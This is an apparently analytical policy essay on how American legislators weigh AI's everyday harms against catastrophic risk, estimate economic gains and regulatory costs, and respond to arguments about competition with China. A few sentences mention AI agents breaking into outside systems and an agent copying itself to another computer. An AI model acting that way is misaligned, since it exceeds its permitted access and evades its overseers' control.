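The fullest evidence of what American legislators thought about AI's risks comes from Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021, following up the email experiment two of them had run, they invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey. Legislators or their staff answered for 129 offices in 44 states.

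Legislators were asked to choose between two statements, even if neither was exactly right. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too hard to address. The second was that those risks are "a major concern" and that innovators need to take them more seriously. Of those who answered, 73% chose the second, with little difference between the parties. On other questions, 65% preferred to start regulating immediately and 96% wanted AI to be carefully managed.

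The parties disagreed much more about what governments should do, and about particular uses of AI:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Governments should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
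| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most of the other Republicans (53% of the total) wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. So a Republican who called AI's risks a major concern might still vote against a regulator or the staff it would need.

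With 129 responses, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but the response rate of about 2% is a bigger problem. Legislators who responded may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, or more enthusiastic, and nobody can tell which. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, though correcting for this would barely change the 73% because the parties answered that question so similarly. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is too wide to be due to chance, even in a sample this small.

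The question behind the 73% compared risks with innovation, so it also doesn't show that legislators put everyday harms ahead of catastrophe. The survey introduced AI with examples such as facial recognition, social media algorithms and self-driving vehicles. Legislators who had those examples in mind in 2021 were probably not thinking about extinction.

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues also traced four state laws through hearings and votes. In these debates, legislators of both parties could usually support transparency, but they tended to divide over racial bias.

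In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of bias. Another representative denied that the bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", arguing that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then stressed that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. He dropped the requirement to prove fairness but kept the one to open the tools to public inspection, without exceptions for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

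The compromise let defendants inspect a tool but did not guarantee that anyone would correct any errors they found. It also suited bail insurers, who lose business when software recommends releasing people without bail. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade group for these insurers, helped draft the bill.

Illinois legislators began with transparency. In 2019 both parties backed a law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Mary Flowers, a Democrat, feared that notice alone would give employers cover to use such systems without addressing racial discrimination. Two years later an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race of their applicants and hires. One Republican supporter called this "dipping our toe in the water", but a few in his party voted against it.

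In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurers' use of data and algorithms, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, testified against it.

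Four laws are too few to show that the subject of race caused the division. When sponsors raised racial bias, they usually also asked more of businesses, so Republicans may have objected to the paperwork as much as to the subject. Racial discrimination also came up in Colorado's facial recognition debate, but the industry opposing that bill was poorly organised. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their sample leaves out any that failed because of such disputes.

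They also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Both parties may accept a disclosure rule, but Republicans as the most they will allow and Democrats as the minimum. The same could be true of frontier AI laws. Members who agree that developers should publish their safety plans may disagree sharply once someone proposes a penalty for a plan that is too weak.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

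Hatz and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Democrats favoured it more in both years, but most Republicans had come to support it by 2023. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, as well as some benefits.

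ChatGPT's release between the two waves may explain much of the change, but so may the year of news coverage and warnings that followed. Local officials also deal with policing, schools and public services, where everyday harms are most visible, and they don't write laws for frontier developers.

Both surveys predate today's AI systems. No one who answered them had seen hundreds of AI agents break into a company, or a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, so their answers are better evidence of how legislators approach an unfamiliar technology than of what they think about AI now.

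Newer polls are smaller or cover different topics. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported an anonymous March poll of 40 Ohio legislators. Only 10% saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs, and 3% thought people should avoid it. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. The percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% is one person.

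In a February 2026 poll, 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). In Britain, YouGov polled more than 100 members of Parliament in 2023. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 63% thought AI's effects would not be fairly distributed, though more were optimistic about AI than pessimistic.

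None of these newer results shows how legislators rank catastrophe against everyday harm. A useful survey would ask them to divide a fixed number of hearings or a fixed sum of money between the two.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many researchers who study bias and labour conditions share that concern, arguing that dramatic warnings take up the attention, money and political effort that people already harmed by AI need.

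*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, appeals to a basic principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep talking about catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether the talk leaves other people worse off.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines, step by step, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In one version, such talk makes AI sound powerful, and the resulting hype and investment draw attention away from those harms. According to the paper, however, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not stop anyone from dealing with biased software. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms by resisting regulation and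 promoting self-regulation. But this version still needs evidence that talk of extinction gave the executives their influence.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, mostly Americans and some British. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Each participant then saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none.

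Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If fear of extinction made people worry less about other harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than those who had read nothing.

Reading headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also slightly raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

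An exception came in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The uncertainty in that estimate allows for a fall of about 0.2 points, but not a large one.

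This is fairly good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of harm. But *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Participants read only five headlines and could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. A committee chair who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on insurance pricing, even if the chair cares more about both subjects than before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiment leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

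The laws states pass give little sign that talk of catastrophe crowds out work on everyday harms. Warnings of catastrophe became much more prominent after ChatGPT, yet states kept passing dozens of laws about everyday harms. In 2026 California enacted several bills on chatbots and on AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, while Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of some large frontier developers, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a technology trade association's summary of the year. States might have passed even more laws on everyday harms without the talk of catastrophe, but nobody has found a way to measure that.

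In Congress, everyday concerns such as electricity bills, which voters see every month, may have crowded out catastrophic risk more than the reverse. In late September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" attempt to control what AI's electricity use costs consumers.

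In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talking about jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern about AI more than talking about extinction. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations that want to mobilise the public. Emphasising everyday harms could backfire for anyone whose main worry is catastrophe, because a legislator who hears only about jobs may respond with a retraining programme, which would not prevent an engineered pandemic.

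### Measures that serve both

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. For legislators, the overlap depends on the measure:

| Measure | Use against everyday harm | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Reveal patterns of fraud or injury | Reveal escapes and attacks by agents |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Lets staff report a product that harms children | Lets staff report a dangerous model |
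| Outside audits | Can check for bias or unsafe advice | Can check safeguards against weapons and hacking |
| Stronger security at utilities and banks | Stops ordinary thieves | Limits damage from a large AI-assisted attack |
| Notice to job applicants | Tells people that software is judging them | Almost none |
| Secure storage of model weights | Little | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model |

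How much of this overlap exists in practice depends on the law's wording. If the law requires reports only of incidents that might kill more than 50 people, those reports won't cover a chatbot that harms children one at a time. An auditor assigned to examine bioweapons safeguards has no reason to look at how AI is used in hiring. Legislators can widen the scope, but then the agency needs enough staff to sort the reports. Otherwise, if it receives 100,000 complaints about rude chatbots, it may overlook the one about an AI agent that copied itself to another computer.

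A legislator who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still vote to improve a utility's security, because doing so also protects against ordinary crime. When the water utility in Monterrey changed its default passwords, it protected itself against a bored teenager as well as an AI-assisted attacker.

Specialists' time is harder to share. An engineer at CAISI who spends a month testing whether a model can help design a pathogen can't spend that month testing whether it encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The two tests also need different experts, a biologist for the first and a child psychologist for the second. If an agency has money for only one more post, legislators or the agency's managers have to choose which expert to hire.

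Preventing catastrophes can also conflict with reducing everyday harms. A company that scans private conversations for signs of a weapons plot may catch a terrorist, but it will also read the conversations of millions of innocent people. Legislators who regard loss of privacy as an everyday harm have to decide how much of it to accept for the extra protection.

When two measures compete for the same money, it makes more sense to compare how much harm each would prevent than to ask which kind of harm is worse. Suppose $10 million a year could either cut losses from AI-assisted fraud by $30 million or pay for tests that lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.10% to 0.08%. The tests would prevent an average of $20 million in losses a year, so the fraud programme looks better. If the tests lowered the chance to 0.06%, they would prevent $40 million and be the better choice.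 After a year, officials could check the fraud figure against bank records, but they would have no comparable way to tell whether the tests had lowered the chance to 0.08% or 0.06%. A legislator who funds only what officials can measure would therefore choose the fraud programme even if the tests would prevent greater losses.

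## Counting economic gains and the cost of rules

A safety rule has an economic cost if it delays or prevents something useful, or uses up money that people would have spent on something better. To estimate that cost, legislators need to know roughly how much AI will add to the economy and how much of that gain the rule would take away.

Legislators usually describe the gains through particular people and places. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether AI could save a family in North Charleston money on a mortgage, protect a senior in Columbia from fraud or bring jobs to Spartanburg. He also said that roughly 20% of small businesses already used AI to lower their costs, and that this meant lower prices for consumers, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability,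 American Innovation* (2026). Whether the savings reach consumers depends on competition, because the owner of a shop that saves money on bookkeeping may keep the difference instead of cutting prices.

Democrats also cite gains from AI. Senator Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland thought it could help businesses grow and make government and financial services more efficient (Office of Senator Angela Alsobrooks, 2026). State committees on AI have listed benefits including drug discovery, earlier detection of disease, and chatbots that answer residents' questions about public services.

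### Two accounts at the Senate Banking Committee

The committee called its June hearing "AI and the American Dream". Scott and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both said that AI had great potential and also carried risks, and both wanted to stay ahead of China. But they counted different things:

| | Scott | Warren |
|---|---|---|
| Main gains | Cheaper services, stronger small businesses, less fraud | "Tremendous promise", if the public shares in it |
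| Jobs | Workers need tools and training | Congress should tax AI to pay for education and apprenticeships |
| Main economic danger | Rules that hamper innovation or push it overseas | Debt, a financial crash and higher electricity bills |

Warren's case rested largely on how companies pay for data centres. In a January letter to the Treasury, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that AI and technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres but had only $1.4 trillion of their own to put in by 2028. Ordinary borrowing, such as bonds, would cover about $200 billion of the gap, and most of the rest would have to come from less transparent arrangements, such as loans from private investment funds.

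Sarah Myers West co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) explained that a crash could spread because pension funds and insurers supply much of the private lenders' money, and the seven largest technology companies make up about a third of the stock market. She cited an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth.

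West also warned that a $1 trillion fall in share prices might reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion, which she called a significant shock. That is less than 0.2% of what American households spend in a year. At the same ratio, though, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $700 billion, or more than 3%, which would probably mean a serious recession. So her argument depends on how likely the larger crash is, and she gave no probability for it.

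Some people can see a data centre as a gain while others see the same one as a danger. West reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. Construction adds to economic output and employs people while it lasts. But the spending is a cost that companies take on in the hope of a benefit, and if customers never want the services, the country will have used up steel, electricity and engineers' time that other industries needed. A legislator who counts both the $700 billion and the services the data centres will provide as benefits of AI has counted part of the gain twice.

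Figures on electricity prices need similar care. Warren said that household prices had risen more than 16% since President Trump took office, but gas prices and grid repairs also affect those prices. West's figure of 267% over five years is the highest recorded rise in wholesale power prices near data centres, not an average, and wholesale power makes up only part of a household's bill.

Warren asked each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies if their investments failed. West said no, and Will Rinehart of the think tank AEI said "Goodness no", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, didn't answer directly.

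Rinehart and Warren also agreed that the government lacked data. Rinehart wanted better statistics on how AI changes people's work. That day, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make a Treasury office collect information on how much financial companies stand to lose if AI investments fail (Senate Banking Committee, *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Both proposals would be useful whichever of the hearing's two accounts is right.

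### From faster tasks to a richer country

Some of the widest disagreements about AI's economic value come from measuring different things. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, collected studies of workers, companies and whole labour markets for the senators:

| Who researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|
| 5,179 customer support agents | 14% more problems solved per hour, and about 34% more among novices |
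| Software developers in three field experiments | About 26% more tasks completed |
| 16 experienced programmers using early-2025 tools | Tasks took 19% longer |
| 25,000 Danish workers | Time savings of 2.8%, with no measurable effect on pay or employment |
| More than 12,000 companies in the EU and US | Productivity 4% higher where companies adopted AI |

These results can all be correct. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by 25%, and the task takes up a fifth of someone's week. That person saves 5% of the week. If only half the staff use the tool, the company saves 2.5% of its staff time, and it earns nothing unless people do something useful with that time. Legislators should also be careful with users' own reports, because the programmers in the smallest study mistakenly believed AI had made them 20% faster.

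The study of 12,000 companies fits poorly with Scott's argument about small businesses. Medium and large companies got most of the benefit, while the smallest had no statistically significant gain. The smallest may still have gained something, but the study gives little support to the idea that AI is already making them more competitive. Companies that spent more on software and training gained more, and small ones often have little to spend on either.

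Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more. In 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise American productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, or about 15% in total. Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Legislators can easily check his calculation, which reaches roughly that figure by multiplying three estimates: AI could affect about 20% of tasks, companies would find it profitable to use for about 23% of those within the decade, and it would cut the cost of each by about 14%.

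The forecasts use slightly different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. Goldman's decade began once most companies were using AI, while Acemoglu's began immediately and included the years when companies would still be learning to use it. Goldman also assumed that AI would take over far more work. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early chatbots, so his figure probably understates what the AI agents of 2026 can do. Goldman's forecast could be too high if companies are slow to reorganise. Rinehart noted that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s but did not finish until the 1940s, because the largest gains came only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work.

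Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will give the economy a single boost or make it grow faster permanently. Rinehart illustrated the difference with a comparison from economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere. A light bulb raises output as people install it, and then the effect stops growing. A microscope helps scientists make further discoveries, so it can keep raising growth. Suppose AI either raises output by 4% once or adds 0.4 percentage points to growth every year. After ten years, output is about 4% higher in both cases. After thirty, it is still 4% higher in the first case but almost 13% higher in the second.

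Stuart Russell's $14 quadrillion estimate, which senators heard in 2023, is the present value of gains far into the future from AI that can do whatever people can. Comparing it with one year's compliance costs would be misleading, because almost any rule would look affordable, or almost any delay far too expensive.

### Counting jobs

Estimates of job losses depend heavily on the comparison group. Rinehart described research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues on the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in these occupations fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no strong evidence in monthly employment data that AI had affected jobs.

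The economist Jed Kolko suggested that the difference arises because occupations that use a lot of AI are unusual in other ways too. Many of them, for instance, hired too many people during the pandemic and might have cut junior posts anyway. Brynjolfsson's group tried to allow for shocks that hit whole companies, but that can't rule out everything that affects one occupation more than another.

West counted 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, about 5% of that year's announced job losses. She acknowledged that companies may prefer to blame new technology for cuts they would have made anyway. The figure also excludes employers who quietly stop hiring, which may be the most likely way for young workers to lose out.

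The day before the hearing, Anthropic, whose products might cause some of the job losses, published plans for three levels of disruption: unemployment of 5%, unemployment of 10%, and an "unprecedented" level that it did not specify (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). The unemployment rate was then 4.3%. Rinehart likewise advised Congress to prepare for several outcomes instead of picking one forecast, which seems sensible when good researchers disagree about what has already happened.

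### Eighteen state reports on AI

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied state committees set up to examine AI. At the time, 31 states had such committees, and the researchers read the reports of all 18 that had published one. Some committees belonged to legislatures and others to governors, so the reports show what state policymakers considered, not only legislators. Responsible government of AI was a reason for the committee's work in 15 reports, economic growth in 11, and better public services in 10.

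The researchers picked out nine areas: government services, workforce and economy, health, education, climate, transport, public safety, entertainment and marketing, and agriculture. For each area, they gave each report 0 points if it left out the benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them in depth. They scored risks the same way. With 18 reports, an area could total at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks.

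| Area | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | 30 (83%) | 21 (58%) |
| Health | 23 (63%) | 17 (47%) |
| Agriculture | Discussed | 0 |

They then compared the two scores for each state and area using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. The test statistic was 330.0 (p < 0.0001), so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Scores from the same state tend to be similar, which can make such a result look stronger than it is, so the researchers ran a further analysis to account for this.

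A more serious weakness in the finding is that the reports often described risks such as bias and misinformation in general terms instead of tying them to hospitals or farms. A committee that wrote ten pages on privacy in general and one paragraph on health records might therefore get a low risk score for health. The scores are good evidence that committees thought about benefits in more practical detail, but not that they cared less about risk.

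Catastrophic risks received much less attention. None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appears in 48% of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison. They say in one place that 13% of the reports covered cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and in another that 16% did, compared with 57% of the research documents. Three of 18 reports would be 16.7%, so the higher figure is probably right. The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because the research documents were all about AI's risks, while the committees also had to consider how to run a state government. The reports also all came out before the incidents of 2026.

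Some committees treated AI's possible benefits as though they had already been achieved. They wrote about using AI to manage energy and protect the environment but rarely mentioned the energy AI itself consumes. New Jersey's committee warned that the longer the state waited, the harder it would be to expand its use of AI. Of that committee's 35 outside advisers, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

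### Compliance, delay and small firms

Legislators have far less evidence about what rules cost. Scott wanted them to ask how a regulation would affect lending by small local banks, new companies and households that need to borrow. These are good questions, but a legislator who asked only these would reject a rule that slightly slowed lending, even if it prevented a banking collapse.

Compliance is the easiest cost to count, since it consists mostly of staff, auditors and paperwork, but published estimates can differ because they rest on different assumptions about what companies already do. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used figures from a study for the European Commission to estimate that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on that study objected that the think tank had assumed companies did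 none of the required work already. The estimate also mainly concerned uses such as hiring software, so it is of little help in judging laws on frontier models.

The cost of California's SB 53 is also easy to misstate, because several of the companies it covers had published safety plans before the law required them to. If a company already spends $20 million a year on safety testing and the law makes it spend $22 million, the law costs it $2 million a year. A lobbyist may quote the whole $22 million, while a supporter may say the law costs nothing because companies already do the testing.

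Delaying a model's release can cost more than the paperwork that rules require. Under an executive order that Trump signed in early June 2026, the government can vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Huamani reported, though companies take part voluntarily. If a new model were worth $24 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces, a month's delay would cost them about $2 billion. The cost would be lower if the company used the month for work it had to do anyway, and part of it might be worth paying if the testers found a flaw that criminals would have exploited.

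A rule that delays a new AI model by a month may hold back little of AI's economic benefit, because Rinehart's evidence suggests that most companies are held up by training, software and the need to reorganise. A hospital that will take three years to change how it keeps records loses very little if a new model is released in July instead of June. Critics of regulation sometimes count the delay as if it held back everything AI might do for the economy. On that assumption, a month's delay would cost $100 billion if AI eventually added 4% to an American economy of about $30 trillion.

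Amodei wanted rules as rigorous as those of the Federal Aviation Administration, so that a model that failed its safety tests could not go on sale. But a new type of airliner usually takes at least five years to certify, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. Regulators could require testing as aviation does, but they would have to complete it much faster.

Fixed costs hurt small firms most. A $500,000 audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, and a quarter of revenue for one with sales of $2 million. The EU's privacy law offers some evidence of what can happen. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or have mishandled people's data, but others might have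 become successful products. This loss is easy to overlook because a company that never started has no customers to interview.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid most of this problem by putting their main duties on a few very large developers. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would need an enormous sum for computing even without the cost of an audit. Rules on the use of AI reach many more businesses. In *AI brings opportunities, challenges to credit unions* (2026), America's Credit Unions told the Banking Committee that AI was speeding up loan decisions and reducing paperwork, and asked policymakers to tailor any new requirements.

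Differing state laws add another cost, because a company may have to do similar work several times. In *TPA Urges Senate Banking Committee to Embrace Pro-Innovation AI Policies* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance called for one federal framework to replace the "growing patchwork". A House subcommittee had already held a hearing on the issue in September 2025, under a title that presented the choice as a national strategy or "Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). But the number of state laws is a poor measure of this cost, because some of them overlap. New York has brought its frontier law into line with California's, so a developer can use much of the same work for both.

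### Can good governance avoid the cost?

On 23 September 2026, Miriam Vogel told a House panel led by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that effective governance of AI doesn't slow innovation. Vogel runs EqualAI, a non-profit that trains executives in responsible AI, so she has an interest in companies believing this. She urged companies to manage AI's risks from design to everyday use, and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had turned into crises (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

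The simulations support the claim that poor governance is dangerous, but they aren't evidence about how safeguards affect speed. Testing that would require comparing how quickly similar companies with and without the safeguards released useful products.

Some of the research in Rinehart's testimony comes closer. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those with access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but 17% worse than other students once they lost access. A version designed to tutor them gave similar gains in practice and largely avoided the later harm. In a study of business tasks, people who got a short introduction to the AI did better than those who only got access to it. So some restrictions and training can make AI more useful, at least inside a school or company that chooses them.

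Accidents can also slow an industry more than precautions would have. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, and the affair cost Boeing around $20 billion. A milder case occurred in AI in September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models as companies disclosed further cases of agents breaking into outside systems, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If better controls would have prevented the break-ins, they might have saved OpenAI some time.

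But a company can drop a safeguard it chose for its own product if it doesn't work, while a legislature may take years to repeal one it imposed on every company. The fall in new apps after the EU's privacy law shows that compulsory rules can reduce innovation. Vogel's claim is plausible for well-designed safeguards that companies would benefit from anyway. Legislators should expect a cost from a rule that makes companies delay or give up a profitable product, and ask whether the protection is worth it.

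### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs the country $2 billion a year, including compliance, delay and lost competition. Counting only money, the rule pays for itself if it prevents an average loss of more than $2 billion a year. That average is the cost of a disaster multiplied by how much the rule reduces its yearly probability.

| Size of the disaster | Reduction in yearly chance needed to break even |
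|---|---|
| $1 billion | Impossible |
| $10 billion | 20 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 2 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |

The rule, which costs $2 billion a year, saves more than it costs on average if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.2%. It can't do so for a $1 billion loss, because even if that disaster were certain to happen every year and the rule always prevented it, the country would spend $2 billion to save $1 billion.

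Legislators who don't know the probabilities can still work out which ones would justify the rule. If the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is only 0.1%, even a perfect rule isn't worth the money. If it is 1%, the rule has to prevent just over a fifth of such disasters to be worthwhile. A senator who is unsure whether the rule will work, and thinks it equally likely to do nothing or to cut the chance by a full percentage point, should use the average, half a point, and vote for it.

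Anyone can abuse this calculation by assuming a bigger disaster. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, the rule breaks even by reducing the risk by 0.0002 percentage points, which is far too small to measure. Opponents can do the same with benefits. If they assume a rule has a one-in-a-million chance of losing Russell's $14 quadrillion, it appears to cost $14 billion. When the answer depends on a probability that small, the multiplication adds nothing, so legislators should look at the evidence for each step towards the disaster or the benefit.

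Counting deaths can greatly change the result. Federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess regulations. A pandemic that killed 100,000 Americans would therefore be a loss of $1.3 trillion, excluding damage to business, and the $2 billion rule would break even if it reduced the probability of that pandemic by about 0.15 percentage points. Some legislators dislike putting a dollar value on life, but leaving deaths out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

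The same value applies to lives that AI might save. If a new medical model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying its benefits by a month would result in more than 800 deaths, a loss valued at almost $11 billion. Delaying a model's release by a month would rarely delay a treatment by a full month, since a new drug still has to go through years of trials. But a rule that held back medical research for several years could lead to more deaths than the accident it was meant to prevent.

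A simple average also treats a loss the country can recover from the same as one it can't. Congress can repeal a rule that proves too expensive, and most of the loss will have been temporary. If people permanently lost control of AI, no later Congress could correct the mistake. This is a reason to pay more than the break-even price for protection against such an outcome. The reason is weaker when the rule is itself hard to undo, such as one that drives a whole industry abroad.

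The people who pay for a rule may not be the people it protects. Developers and their customers would bear most of the $2 billion, while almost anyone could be a victim of a trillion-dollar disaster. No AI company could pay $1 trillion in compensation, so even a company that expected to be sued has less reason to prevent such a loss than the public does. AI's economic gains are also uneven. West cited an analysis by the investment firm Bridgewater, which found that chipmakers' profits would make up a material part of AI's contribution to growth. Those profits do little for a 23-year-old who can't find a first job in software.

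This mismatch is larger for state legislators. California has about 12% of the American population. Suppose Californian companies bore the whole $2 billion and the $1 trillion disaster would hurt all Americans equally. A legislator who counted only Californians' losses would put them at about $120 billion and would want the rule to cut the yearly chance of disaster by roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than eight times the national figure.

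## Testing the argument from competition with China

A safety rule can be worth its cost inside the United States and still lose votes because of China. The argument that persuades many legislators makes four claims:

1. Safeguards slow American AI companies.
2. China does not slow its own.
3. China therefore takes the lead in AI.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the safeguards reduce.

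Legislators should vote against the safeguards if they accept all four, but they need another reason to do so if they reject even one. The answer also depends on the safeguard, since a two-year ban on training new models would cause a much longer delay than a two-week security test.

### Cruz, Altman and the hearing of May 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued from competition with China at a hearing with four technology executives on 8 May 2025. "America has to beat China in the AI race," he said (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, that the American economy was now more than 50% larger, and that technology and shale drilling explained nearly all of the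 difference.

Cruz's comparison of the American and EU economies since 1993 is weak evidence about AI safety rules. The American population has grown by about 30% since then and the EU's by well under 10%, and adjusting for price differences removes most of the gap between the two economies. Shale drilling has nothing to do with internet regulation. China is an awkward example for Cruz, because its technology companies grew large under a government that controls the internet far more tightly than Europe does.

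Sam Altman's testimony that day differed sharply from what he had told senators two years earlier. In May 2023 he said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In 2025 he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the executives whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Goldman (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens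 of times in 2023 and that the subject was notably absent in 2025.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, offered an explanation, writing that he had watched AI leaders embrace regulation and then back away from it once President Trump returned to office (Axios, 2025). Altman may also have changed his mind about China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and when Cruz asked how far ahead the United States was, Altman said "not a huge amount of time".

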